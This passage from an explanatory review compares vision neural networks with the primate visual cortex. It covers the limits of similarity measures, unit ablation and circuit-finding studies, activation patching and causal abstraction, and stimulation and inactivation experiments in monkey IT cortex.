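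To study the organisation of the units, Bertram and his co-authors reversed the approach of RSA. They treated each unit, instead of each image, as a point, positioned it according to its responses to the images, and measured how closely the cloud of units in one network resembled the cloud in another. They ran each kind of training 20 times, with these average results:

| Measure | Ordinary networks | Networks with specialist units |
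|---|---|---|
| RSA score against ordinary networks | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| Similarity of unit organisation to ordinary networks | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred digits | 31.8% | 28.2% |

The specialist networks were as similar to the ordinary networks, by RSA, as the ordinary networks were to each other, but they were far less similar by the other measure. Units in the specialist networks also had a stronger tendency to connect with units that preferred the same digit.

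The difference in accuracy on blurred digits is small but statistically significant, so the organisation that RSA did not detect may affect how a network behaves on unusual images. RSA can also easily give the wrong result on ten kinds of digit, because any network that sorts them accurately must put them in well-separated groups. This probably allows fewer different geometries than a varied set of photographs would.

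Bertram and colleagues also analysed recordings from the retina and V1 of mice. Even a random sample of about 5% of the neurons scored close to the maximum on RSA when compared with the full population. We may therefore learn little from a high score about what the other 95% are doing. The researchers still consider RSA informative about what someone could read out of a population for a given set of images.

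### Strong signals and important ones

A feature can be essential to a network's output yet have little effect on the distances between the network's activation patterns. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that answered two yes-or-no questions about strings of 0s and 1s. A weighted sum of the inputs was enough to answer the easy question, while the hard one required a much more complicated calculation. The network learned to answer both perfectly on new inputs, but in its second-to-last layer the easy answer accounted for over 50% of the variance in activity and the hard answer for only about 5%.

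This imbalance distorts RSA. The network that answered both questions equally well scored as very similar to networks that answered only the easy one and very different from networks that answered only the hard one. Even networks trained only on the hard question did not score as particularly similar to each other. Someone who had only the RSA scores might reasonably conclude that the first network did not compute an answer to the hard question.

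Lampinen and colleagues identify two main causes. First, networks tend to learn simple features first, and features learned early take up more of the activity. When the researchers trained a network on the hard question first, the gap narrowed. Second, a complicated feature can be computed in more ways. A network that detects when exactly one of two inputs is on, for instance, can draw its internal boundaries in several places, and each choice gives a different geometry, so two networks can compute the same thing with activity that doesn't match.

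This also makes it harder to use one brain as a standard for another, because some of the apparent noise between individuals may be important features that they compute differently. It might explain why such different networks match the brain about equally well. If a few simple or common features dominate the activity of every network, nearly any training task will produce them. Mehta and Bonner's results with eight categories fit this explanation. But Lampinen and colleagues worked mainly with artificial tasks, and they leave open whether brains have the same bias.

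In an extreme case, a system's activity might have no visible relation to what it computes. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting them. The intermediate states carry all the information the calculation needs, but they look meaningless to anyone without the key. The method is usually too slow to be practical, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the need for efficiency may push brains and networks towards simpler formats. Even so, it shows that a system can use information that no ordinary comparison of activity would reveal.

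### Finding the right model among twenty

If similarity scores are a good guide to how a system works, they should at least identify the correct model when it is among the candidates. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) tested this with 20 vision networks and the odd-one-out judgements that Mehta and Bonner also used.

They first fitted each network to the human judgements with a linear transformation, which reweights and mixes the network's features. They then used one fitted network to generate artificial judgements, with as much random variation as real people show. Finally, they fitted all 20 original networks to the artificial judgements from scratch and checked whether the network that had generated them was the best at predicting judgements about new pictures.

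With 4.2 million artificial judgements for training, the network that had generated the data scored highest less than 80% of the time. With 100,000, which is closer to the size of a typical experiment, it scored highest less than half the time. Guessing would be right 5% of the time, so the scores were clearly useful, but the errors were systematic, with one network in particular often scoring highest on data from another. In a larger set of networks, the top-scoring network came from the correct architectural family, convolutional network or transformer, only about 70% of the time.

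Avitan and Golan suspected that networks with more units had an unfair advantage, but cutting every network down to 500 features did not help identify the right one. The main problem was the fitting. Networks that had to change a lot to match human judgements were the hardest to identify afterwards. Less flexible fitting made the right network easier to identify but made all the networks worse at predicting human judgements.

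These simulations involved behaviour, and Avitan and Golan warn that the problem could be more or less severe with neural recordings. The test was easier than any real comparison in one respect, because the candidate models always included the correct one, whereas none of the networks that researchers compare with IT is a copy of it.

### Do hard tasks have only one solution?

Even if similarity scores are weak evidence that networks and brains work alike, the difficulty of object recognition may be another reason to expect it. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins argue that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to do it. Almost any crude measurement can distinguish a black square from a white one, so two systems that can do this may have nothing else in common. Far fewer mechanisms can name a thousand kinds of object at any angle and in any light. Two systems that both manage it are more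 likely to do it in similar ways. On this view, we should expect a good object-recognition network to match IT. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) similarly suggests that networks and brains may align because they face similar tasks and data.

However, doing the same task does not fix a network's geometry, no matter how hard the task is. Take the two-unit layer from the discussion of encoding models, in which unit 1 varied between 0 and 10 with brightness and unit 2 varied between 0 and 1 for animals. Its Spearman correlation with a brain region that distinguished only animals from artefacts was 0. Now multiply the incoming weights and offset of unit 2 by 100, and divide its outgoing weights by 100. Since

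max(0, 100z) = 100 × max(0, z),

the unit's activation becomes 100 times as large, and the smaller outgoing weights exactly cancel the change. The next layer receives the same input as before, so the network gives the same label to every possible image. But the difference between animals and artefacts now dominates the distances, and the correlation with the brain region rises from 0 to 0.87.

In 2025 Lukas Braun, Erin Grant and Andrew Saxe analysed this freedom mathematically in networks without thresholds and showed that such networks can compute the same function with dissimilar activity, or different functions with similar activity. They also found that the freedom shrinks if a network must keep working when its weights change slightly, as a brain presumably must.

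Cao and Yamins could reply that we should consider only the solutions that learning or evolution would actually find. Training is unlikely to multiply one unit's activity by 100 for no reason. Their claim is then empirical, and the evidence for it is mixed. Different networks do resemble IT to a similar degree, as the claim predicts. But Mehta and Bonner's eight-category networks matched IT at least as well as those trained on a thousand categories, which they should not have done if difficulty produced the resemblance. Among the networks that Qian and colleagues tested, the more accurate ones made decisions less like the monkeys'. Lampinen and colleagues think that real constraints may push systems towards the same solutions, but also that systems may merely converge on the easiest features.

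### Better images and stricter measures

Many of these problems arise because features occur together in ordinary photographs, so one remedy is to use images that separate them. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) describes sets of 16 square patches that form one animal in one arrangement and a different animal in another. A system that registers only the patches cannot tell the two pictures apart. The usual test sets shape against texture in a single picture, and a network's score can rise because it has become better at using shape or worse at using texture. The anagrams avoid this because both pictures contain the same patches. Avitan and Golan also recommend choosing images on which the candidate models disagree most.

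Researchers can also make the measures stricter. Muzellec and Kar, for example, test prediction in both directions, from network units to neurons and from neurons to network units. Exame's *A IA pode enxergar o mundo de um jeito diferente do cérebro* (2026) reports that, in the published version of their study, predictions between two monkeys worked in both directions, but the monkeys' neurons failed to predict many features of the networks. Making a network larger, or optimising it for a single task, improved its predictions of neurons but made it harder to predict from neurons. On a benchmark that measures only how well networks predict neurons, such changes would look like progress.

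Lampinen and colleagues doubt that new measures alone will be enough, since most still give more weight to features that produce large changes in activity. Ignoring the size of the changes would be no better, because much of a network's activity is noise that doesn't affect its output. Dujmović and colleagues recommend more use of matrices built in advance from a specific hypothesis, such as that brightness explains the differences between responses. The structure item on the checklist requires this kind of matrix.

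Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues criticised the field's methods more broadly in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2023), arguing that networks predict responses to photographs well but do badly when psychologists vary one feature at a time to test a hypothesis about vision. Tal Golan and colleagues replied in a commentary that deep networks are a language for expressing hypotheses, not a single hypothesis, so the failure of some networks is a reason to build others. James DiCarlo, Yamins and others objected that the critics had offered no better model, and proposed adding more experiments to public benchmarks such as Brain-Score. Malhotra and Bowers also want versions of Brain-Score based on controlled experiments. The two sides agree on at least some of the tests networks should face, but disagree about how much the existing scores have established.

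## Removing and changing units inside a network

Similarity scores can't show which activity a network uses to reach its label. To find out, researchers have to change something inside the network and see what happens to the output. This is easy in a computer program, where an experimenter can set a unit to zero, run thousands of photographs through the network, then restore the unit and move on to the next, keeping everything else the same.

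AlexNet has too many units for anyone to test every combination, so researchers usually start by looking for units that respond to something recognisable.

### Finding candidate units

The simplest way to find out what a unit responds to is to collect the images that most excite it. Another is feature visualisation, which keeps the weights fixed and adjusts an image's pixels to maximise the unit's activation. Collecting images can mislead. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied a unit that responds to curves in InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Many of the photographs that excited it most showed clocks, but the unit was responding to the clocks' curves.

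David Bau and others introduced a more systematic method, Network Dissection, in 2017. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, applied it to a version of VGG-16 that had learned to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. For each unit, they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 1% of positions across all the test images. A separate program marked where each of 1,825 concepts, such as "tree" or "head", appeared in the same images. They then scored the overlap:

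IoU = (positions where the unit is highly active and the concept is present) / (positions where at least one of these holds)

IoU stands for "intersection over union". By definition, a unit is highly active at 1% of positions, so its score for a concept that covers 10% of positions can't exceed 0.1, even if all its highly active positions fall within that concept. Low scores are therefore weaker evidence against a match than they seem, and Bau and colleagues counted scores of 0.04 or higher as matches.

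The 512 units in the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts of objects, 12 materials and 8 colours. One unit matched aeroplanes, although the network was trained only on scene labels, such as "runway" and "hangar". On ImageNet photographs, which were not used in training, a threshold on this unit's activation separated aeroplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The unit therefore carries information about aeroplanes, but these results do not show that the network uses that information.

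### Silencing units in the four-image example

In the two-unit layer from the earlier sections, the activation patterns were (4, 1) for a cat, (3, 1) for a dog, (1, 4) for a car and (1, 3) for a chair. Suppose the next layer applies the rule "animal if unit 1 exceeds unit 2". In the rotated version of the layer, u is positive exactly when unit 1 exceeds unit 2, so the rule "animal if u is above zero" gives the same label to every possible picture. The two networks have the same geometry and the same behaviour, but they react differently when we set a unit to zero:

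| Unit set to zero | Cat | Dog | Car | Chair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | animal | animal | artefact | artefact |
| unit 1 | **artefact** | **artefact** | artefact | artefact |
| unit 2 | animal | animal | **animal** | **animal** |
| u | **artefact** | **artefact** | artefact | artefact |
| v | animal | animal | artefact | artefact |

(Bold marks the errors.) Silencing either original unit breaks the rule. In the rotated network, u is essential and v is idle.

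The example also shows that a network's existing rule can depend on a unit even when the task could be done without it. With unit 1 silenced, unit 2 still has a value of 1 for both animals and 3 or 4 for the artefacts, so a probe could tell them apart perfectly. If we retrained the next layer, it could also classify them without error by learning the rule "animal if unit 2 is below 2".

The result also depends on the value we give the silenced unit. Both original units have an average activation of 2.25. If we fix unit 1 at 2.25 instead of zero, it is still higher than unit 2 for the cat and dog and lower for the car and chair, so every label stays correct. The same is true if we fix unit 2 instead. The rule fails only when we fix both, so by this test neither unit is essential on its own.

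### Do selective units matter more?

If a unit responds to one category and almost nothing else, it seems natural to expect that the network depends on it. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this. They defined a unit's selectivity as

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is its average activation for the category that excites it most and μ_rest is its average for all the others. A unit that averages 9 for one category and 1 for the rest has a selectivity of 8/10, or 0.8. They then silenced units one at a time and measured how much worse the network did overall.

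A unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance. In a small network that read handwritten digits, the correlation between the two was only 0.095. In an 11-layer convolutional network that sorted small photographs into ten categories, it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and in later layers there was no relationship. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, selective units were also no more important than others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that trying to understand a network through its most selective units may be misleading.

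A few months later, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, argued that overall accuracy was the wrong thing to measure. In an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, they silenced a unit that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. A loss of 23 points in one category out of 365 lowers the average by only 0.06 points, so such a loss will rarely show in overall accuracy.

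Many other units had effects like the bed unit's. For more than half of the units in the same layer, silencing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one category by over 10 points, and removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall category by 50 points. Removing a more selective unit also tended to cause a larger drop in the category it affected most. The two findings are therefore compatible, because removing a selective unit can have little effect on average accuracy while greatly reducing accuracy on a few categories.

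Zhou and colleagues also compared the original units with the rotated ones in an experiment. They rotated a layer's activity at random, set one of the new coordinates to zero, and rotated everything back. Without the zeroing, this procedure changes nothing. Silencing actual units harmed recognition of particular categories more than silencing these random directions did. Individual units in AlexNet are therefore not just an arbitrary way of dividing up the activity.

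Bau and colleagues later tested groups of units in their scene network. For each kind of scene, they ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much damage each did when silenced, using the training images, and then silenced whole groups and tested the network on new images. These are the results for ski resorts:

| Units silenced | Telling ski resorts from other scenes (chance 50%) | Naming all 365 scenes (chance 0.27%) |
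|---|---|---|
| none | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| the other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Silencing the top four units reduced ski-resort accuracy to 64.0%. According to Network Dissection, these four responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The researchers had chosen them only because removing them lowered accuracy the most, so it is informative that their concepts fit ski resorts so well. Across the 365 scenes, removing the 20 most important units for a scene reduced its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing all the other units instead reduced it by only 3.6 points.

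The same researchers ran a similar test on an image generator, a network that turns random numbers into pictures. The units' activity produces the picture, so a "tree unit" helps to draw trees instead of responding to them. Silencing 20 tree units in a generator of church scenes removed 53.3% of the tree pixels, and walls appeared where the trees had been. When the researchers forced 20 door units on, doors appeared in sensible places, such as on a wall, but almost never in the sky or on a tree. So even when a group of units has an obvious job, its effect depends on activity in the rest of the network.

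### Spare copies and overlapping circuits

If silencing a unit changes nothing, the network may not use that unit, or other units may do the same job. Some training methods encourage this duplication. Dropout, for example, switches off a random selection of units at each training step. Morcos and colleagues point out that a network can withstand this by holding the same information in several units, so removing any one of them does little harm.

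Zhou and colleagues saw an effect of this kind when they trained AlexNet while randomly switching off half the units in one layer for each batch of images. Removing a single unit from that layer after training impaired recognition of any category far less, and fewer units matched a recognisable concept, although the network's accuracy was only 2% lower. A search for a unit that detects beds might well have found nothing, even though the network could still recognise bedrooms.

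*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) suggests that reliance on removing single units could explain why studies of selectivity disagree. It adds that removing units tests only a network that has finished training, so it can't show whether the network needed to develop selective units. A network trained differently might have solved the same task without them.

One response is to look for circuits, which are sets of units and connections that work together. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* describes a search for the smallest circuit behind each of AlexNet's 1,000 output units. The method scored every connection by its contribution to the output and removed the lowest-scoring ones. Keeping a median of 5.0% of the connections preserved 85% of the original performance, measured by how well the circuit can stand in for the full network. *EXP-CAM*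 (2025) summarises work from 2024 in which Rajaram and colleagues automatically extracted circuits for particular concepts from vision models, then changed the models' predictions by editing those circuits.

Finding a circuit that works doesn't show that it is the only one. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) finds that several partly overlapping circuits in large vision transformers can produce similar behaviour. It suggests treating the result of a circuit search as a range of plausible circuits instead of a single true one. So even if silencing all the units in a set stops a network recognising dogs, it may be too specific to say that those units are how the network recognises them.

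### Reading and rewriting the weights

Rebuilding a set of units is a more demanding test of whether researchers understand it. The best-known attempt involved ten curve detectors in an early layer of InceptionV1, each of which responds most strongly to curves at a different angle.

Cammarata and colleagues first established what these units respond to. For one unit, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into four groups (curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way, and images with no curve) without seeing the unit's activations. The strongest activations nearly always came from curves. But strong activations are rare, and the unit does not activate at all about 89% of the time. When the researchers weighted each activation by its size and frequency, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total. They attributed the rest to labelling errors and misfires,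 and some images that Cammarata had labelled as having no curve did contain faint ones.

They then drew artificial curves to vary one property at a time. Some of these drawings raised the unit's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. Colour and brightness made little difference, and angles activated the unit less than smooth arcs did. But barely visible changes to a drawing could shift the unit's activation by several standard deviations, so the detector is less reliable than its average behaviour suggests.

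Cammarata and colleagues describe this as evidence of causality, meaning that curves themselves, rather than something that tends to accompany them, cause the unit to fire. This claim is about the unit's input and does not establish what the unit does for later layers.

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, next worked out from the weights how earlier units for lines and edges combine to detect curves. They wrote this down as an algorithm and set the weights of a new network by hand to carry it out, with no training. The hand-built units responded to drawn curves much as the trained ones did, across a range of angles and radii, but were less tolerant of colour and texture. This is good evidence that the researchers had understood the main steps of the algorithm, but weaker evidence about how the rest of InceptionV1 uses the result. Testing that requires editing the network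 itself and checking its labels. In related work, researchers removed a detector for right-facing animal heads and necks, and the network then misclassified animals that faced right.

More recent studies have questioned whether the ten units are the right things to study. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found additional curve detectors that no single unit showed. It used sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that express a layer's activity as a combination of a few directions from a large set. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) used drawn curves to test similar detectors in a transformer, so curve detection isn't unique to convolutional networks.

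In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) replaced single directions with small groups of directions. They found that the curve units all read from one continuous curved surface in the layer's activity, so an individual unit is more like a sensor at one place on this surface than a separate detector. In another vision network, the features they recovered typically had two to four dimensions. If they are right, a region of the layer's activity represents "a curve at this angle", and silencing one unit removes only part of that region.

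### Swapping activity and causal abstraction

Silencing a unit shows that the network depends on it, but not what the unit contributes. Activity swapping, also called activation patching or an interchange intervention, is more informative. The experimenter runs the network on one image, records the activity of some units, and puts those values into the same units while the network processes another image. If the units encode whether an animal is present, the network's label should change as that hypothesis predicts.

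In the rotated layer, u passes this test for every pair of pictures. Giving the cat the car's value of u changes its label to "artefact", and giving the car the cat's value changes its label to "animal". Neither original unit passes. If we put the cat's value for unit 1 into the car, the pattern becomes (4, 4), and the label remains "artefact" because unit 1 still doesn't exceed unit 2. But the original network does pass if we swap the difference between its two units and keep their sum fixed. Both networks therefore have an internal state with the same effect on the label, carried by one unit in the rotated network and spread over two in the original.

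Causal abstraction is the general theory behind such tests, and *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* explains it with a task from animal psychology. The task is to judge whether two pairs of things show the same relation. The answer is "yes" for two squares and two smiling faces, because the items within each pair are the same, and also for a square with a circle and a smile with a frown, because the items within each pair are different.

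A natural hypothesis is that the solver first works out B₁, whether the first pair matches, and B₂, whether the second pair matches, and then checks whether B₁ equals B₂. To claim that a network works this way, we have to say which of its units correspond to B₁ and B₂ and how to read their values. Call the hypothesis H, the network L, and the reading rule τ. For every permitted intervention i on the network, the theory requires that

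τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i)),

where ω(i) is the matching intervention on the hypothesis. In other words, we should get the same result whether we change the network, run it and translate the outcome, or translate the change first and run the hypothesis. If we swap in the units for B₁ from a case where the first pair matched, the network should answer as if the first pair matched now, whatever the input shows.

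In a small hand-designed network that meets this condition, two units correspond to B₁. They compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), where x₁ and x₂ are the codes for the first pair, each either 0 or 1. Both units are zero if the pair matches, and one of them is 1 if it doesn't. Both are needed because each is also zero for one of the two kinds of mismatch. Atticus Geiger and colleagues could not find any group of units that corresponded to B₁ or B₂ in a network that had learned the task from examples. They found a correspondence only after rotating the activity, as we had to with the original two-unit layer.

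Allowing such translations creates a problem like that of the three pebbles that "map" three cities. In 2025, Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that if translations can be arbitrarily complicated, almost any network that solves a task can count as carrying out any algorithm for it. A match is therefore informative only if the translation is simple. Researchers usually use rotations or other linear translations. One reason to prefer these is that they have helped predict how language models behave on new versions of a task. A match is much weaker evidence if it holds only for the images used to find it.

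This method is hard to apply to object recognition because nobody has a short procedure for telling dogs from teapots that could serve as the hypothesis. The account of how lines and edges combine into curves comes closer, but it covers only the first few layers.

### States that never occur naturally

In the swapping example, none of the four pictures produces the pattern (4, 4), in which both units are fully active. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show that this is a general problem. Suppose the patterns for one category fill a disc of radius r. The points (r, 0) and (0, r), measured from the centre, both lie on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, about 1.41r from the centre. The only shape that avoids this is a box with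 its sides parallel to the axes. Grant and colleagues also found unnatural activity with three methods commonly used on language models.

Often this does no harm. If a direction has no effect on later layers, like v in the two-unit example, an intervention can push the activity any distance along it without changing the output. An unnatural value may also have the same effect as a natural one if both are on the same side of the boundary between two labels.

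But an unnatural state can also produce the expected label by the wrong route. Grant and colleagues construct a network with three thresholded units whose activations add up to a score for category A. Natural patterns for A activate the first unit or the second, and natural patterns for category B activate none. The third unit computes

max(0, a + b − c − d)

from its four inputs, and it is silent for every natural pattern. Now a researcher takes the pattern (0, 0, 1, 0), which belongs to B, and adds the average difference between A patterns and B patterns. The result is (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The first two units stay silent, but the third becomes 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5, so the network answers "A". The researcher would probably conclude that the intervention had worked through the network's normal way of recognising A, when in fact it had activated a unit that never normally takes part.

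Some side effects appear only in certain contexts. In an extended version of this example, the altered network still answers "A" when another signal is below 0.75, but answers "C" when it is higher. Without the intervention, the signal would have to exceed 1 to produce "C". An experimenter who tested only values below 0.75 would miss this side effect.

Even simple ablation raises this problem, because the experimenter has to choose a replacement value. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their average did more damage than setting them to zero, the opposite of what happens in the two-unit layer. Zero may do less damage because many units are silent for most images, so later layers often receive zero from them and seldom the average. Grant and colleagues recommend measuring how far an intervention moves activity from its natural range and testing the intervention in many contexts.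 They also trained the procedure that chooses the intervention to stay closer to natural activity. This worked in their tests, but they have no reliable way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones.

### Why use does not settle content

The unit-removal experiments show that networks use some of their activity to reach particular labels. This answers the third question on the checklist for those units, at least if removing them does damage because the network loses information and not because it enters an unnatural state. The experiments don't show what the activity is about.

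Dujmović and colleagues trained networks that relied on one altered pixel to label each photograph. Silencing the units that detect this pixel would presumably ruin such a network's ability to label dogs, but it would be odd to say that units responding to a single pixel represent dogs.

Ordinary networks have the same problem in a milder form. The bed unit in AlexNet might respond to beds, to rumpled bedding, or to any wide, soft surface near the floor. These nearly always appear together in photographs of bedrooms, so silencing the unit would do the same damage whichever one it responds to. We also cannot infer what a unit represents from the categories that become harder to recognise without it. Zhou and colleagues found a unit that responded to trade signs on white backgrounds, and removing it mainly hurt the recognition of ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles.

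To narrow down what a unit represents, researchers have to vary the possible features separately, as Cammarata and colleagues did with drawn curves, and combine the results with interventions. Even then, more than one description may fit the results. A unit in a later layer of InceptionV1 looked like a detector for upward-facing curves, with unexplained responses at two other angles. In photographs, it responded to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. Cammarata and colleagues think it is better described as a detector for tilted circles in three dimensions, but admit that such descriptions involve judgement.

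A network's mistakes are another source of evidence. Bau and colleagues made tiny changes to a photograph of a ski resort, invisible to a person, so that the network classified it as a bedroom. The units for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active, while units for beds, heads and sofas became active where the photograph showed none of these things. Across 1,000 altered images, the units whose activity changed most were those most important to the correct category and the wrong one.

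This looks like misrepresentation, because false signals of beds explain the network's false answer of "bedroom". Harding's test would also restore the original activity of the snow and bed units and check whether the network answers "ski resort" again. Even if it does, someone could say that the bed units represent a certain pattern of pixels, which beds usually produce and which the researchers had added to the photograph. On that description, the units were right, and the network made its mistake later, when it treated the pattern as a sign of a bedroom.

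## Causal tests in the visual cortex, and why they are harder

To judge whether a network copies the right features of IT, we need to know which of IT's features the rest of the brain uses. Recordings alone can't show this, as Pohl and colleagues point out, so experimenters have to change the neural response. In visual cortex, they do this by passing a current through an electrode, injecting a drug that silences neurons, or using light to control neurons genetically altered to respond to it.

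### Stimulating face-selective sites

In the best-known experiment of this kind in IT, Afraz, Kiani and Esteky (*Microstimulation of inferotemporal cortex influences face categorization*, 2006) trained two macaques to judge whether a picture showed a face. Each picture appeared for 54 milliseconds, with visual noise covering part or all of it. The monkey then looked at a target on the left for "face" or on the right for "not a face", and received juice for a correct answer. When the picture was pure noise, the researchers rewarded half of the answers at random.

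They chose faces partly because face-selective neurons sit together in clusters. A current excites many neurons around the electrode tip at once, so it has a clear meaning only if those neurons have similar preferences. To measure the preference at each site, the researchers used

d′ = (M_f − M_n) / √((σ_f² + σ_n²) / 2),

where M_f and M_n are the average responses to faces and non-faces, and σ_f² and σ_n² are the variances of those responses. A site with a d′ above 1 counted as face-selective. During the task, they delivered a weak current for 50 milliseconds on randomly chosen trials, beginning 0, 50 or 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared. The remaining trials had no current.

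To describe the effect, they fitted a curve to the monkey's choices. With a single current condition, it is

P(face) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + βx + λI)).

Here x describes the picture, from −100 for a clear non-face through 0 for pure noise to 100 for a clear face. I is 1 if the current is on and 0 if it is off. If α is 0, β is 0.05 and λ is 0.5, the monkey answers "face" to pure noise 50% of the time without the current and 62% of the time with it. For a fairly clear face (x = 80), the figures are 98% and 99%, so the current changes the monkey's answers most when the picture is ambiguous. Turning on the current has the same effect as raising x by λ/β = 10.

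The current shifted choices significantly towards "face" at 19 of 31 face-selective sites, but at only one of the 55 other sites. That site had a d′ of 0.94, just below the cut-off. The current never shifted choices significantly away from "face". When it was delivered between 50 and 100 milliseconds, the shift was larger at more face-selective sites, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation was absent when the current was delivered in the first 50 milliseconds, before visual signals normally reach IT. This is a good control because the monkey, the electrode and the current were all the same.

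Afraz and his co-authors also ruled out some simpler explanations. The non-face pictures included bodies with the face hidden, so the monkeys could not succeed just by detecting animals. The "face" target was on the left for both monkeys, but one had electrodes in the left hemisphere and the other in the right. A tendency to look away from the stimulated side would therefore have affected their choices in opposite ways.

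Stimulation in IT can also affect judgements of shape. *Effects of Microstimulation in the Anterior Intraparietal Area during Three-Dimensional Shape Categorization* reports that stimulating eight IT sites in one monkey shifted its choices by an average of 12% towards the three-dimensional shape that the neurons preferred. Stimulating a parietal area in the same monkey biased its choices towards "concave" at every position tested. Stimulation can therefore change a decision in a way that doesn't match what the nearby neurons prefer.

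### A body patch that affected choices about houses

Afraz and his co-authors tested only one decision, between faces and everything else. *It is not just the category* (Kumar, Mergan and Vogels, 2022) tested several decisions during stimulation of a patch of IT that responds most strongly to bodies. When two monkeys had to choose between animals and objects, the current shifted choices towards "animal" in all 31 sessions at the main sites, as the neurons' preferences would predict. But it also increased "face" choices when the alternative was an object, and "house" choices in the one monkey that did that task.

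The monkeys had learned to look up when they saw animals, and later to do the same for faces and houses. The current might therefore have produced a signal for "animal", making the monkeys look up, which now also meant "house". To check, Kumar and colleagues gave each of four categories its own direction of eye movement. The current then increased "animal" choices in one monkey and reduced them in the other.

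Both monkeys had electrodes in the right hemisphere, but the animal target was on the left for one and on the right for the other. The current had therefore favoured the left, the side opposite the electrodes, in both monkeys. The researchers swapped the targets and retrained the second monkey, and the current now increased its choices of animals over objects. But a pull towards the left can't explain every result, because after the swap the current made both monkeys choose animals over houses more often, even though their animal targets were on opposite sides.

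Kumar and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the combination of category, task and target position. They point out that nobody knows how specific the 2006 effect was to faces. Moeller, Crapse and colleagues (2017) partly answer this in *The effect of face patch microstimulation on perception of faces and objects*. Current at the centre of a face patch strongly affected how monkeys perceived faces. According to Neuroscience News' *Altered Perceptions*, it did not affect their perception of many other objects, but it did affect their perception of apples, cartoon houses and even some objects that did not activate the patch. The patch's activity therefore influences decisions about faces, but it may concern something broader, such as a face-like shape.

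### Silencing small regions of IT

Stimulation shows that activity can influence a decision, but not that the decision normally depends on it. Rajalingham and DiCarlo (2019), in *Reversible Inactivation of Different Millimeter-Scale Regions of Primate IT*, tested for this dependence by injecting muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, at 25 sites in the IT of two monkeys. They did not look for clusters, which makes their results more relevant to ordinary objects. On each trial, the monkey saw a picture for a tenth of a second and then chose which of two objects had been in it. There were six or ten pairs of objects, including chair and dog, and elephant and bear.

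They measured performance with a behavioural version of d′, which describes how well a monkey tells two objects apart. A monkey that favours neither object is right on a fraction Φ(d′/2) of trials, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A d′ of 2, for example, means 84% correct. Silencing a site lowered d′ by 0.2 on average, which would reduce that 84% to about 82%. For the most affected pair at each site, d′ fell by 0.44, which would reduce the 84% to 78%. For the least affected pair, it fell by 0.06, too little to distinguish from no change.

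With so many pairs, some will look badly affected just by chance. Rajalingham and DiCarlo therefore used half of the trials to find the most and least affected pairs and the other half to measure the effects. They also compared each session with others before and after it. In control experiments without muscimol, they found no significant deficit.

Silencing different sites affected different pairs, and neighbouring sites tended to affect the same ones. Silencing a site also impaired performance more on the pairs that its neurons distinguished well. This suggests that the monkeys used the information found in the recordings, which connects two items on the checklist. The result resembles the AlexNet finding that removing a more selective unit caused a larger drop in performance on the category it affected most.

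The deficits are small, perhaps because the rest of IT was still working, including the whole of IT in the other hemisphere. But Rajalingham and DiCarlo note that earlier researchers often found surprisingly modest effects even after removing large parts of IT on both sides. Performance fell by only 10 to 15 percentage points, where a complete loss would have been 40. Either other areas can support much of recognition, or the animals had time to adapt after surgery.

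Experimenters have also silenced neurons with light. In *Optogenetic and pharmacological suppression of spatial clusters of face neurons*, Afraz, Boyden and DiCarlo suppressed clusters of face neurons while monkeys judged whether a face was male or female. They found that these clusters help monkeys tell faces from each other, not just from other things.

### Illusory faces and imaginary stripes

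Monkeys in these experiments can only choose between the answers on offer, but a person can describe what they see. *Facephenes and rainbows* (Schalk, Kapeller and colleagues, 2017) reports on one neurosurgery patient who had electrodes in the brain for clinical reasons. When the researchers stimulated face-selective sites, the patient saw illusory faces on top of other objects. Stimulating colour-selective sites produced rainbows instead, so the experience depended on where the current went. Discover's *Facephenes* quotes the patient telling an experimenter, "your face kind of changes into an anime character".

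Discover describes the main advance as showing that activity in this region is sufficient for seeing a face, when earlier work had shown only that disrupting it impairs face perception. "Sufficient" here assumes a brain that otherwise works normally. In 2012, Josef Parvizi and colleagues stimulated the same region in another patient, who reported distorted faces but no new ones. Because each study had one patient, it is hard to know whether the difference comes from the patients, the electrodes or the questions asked.

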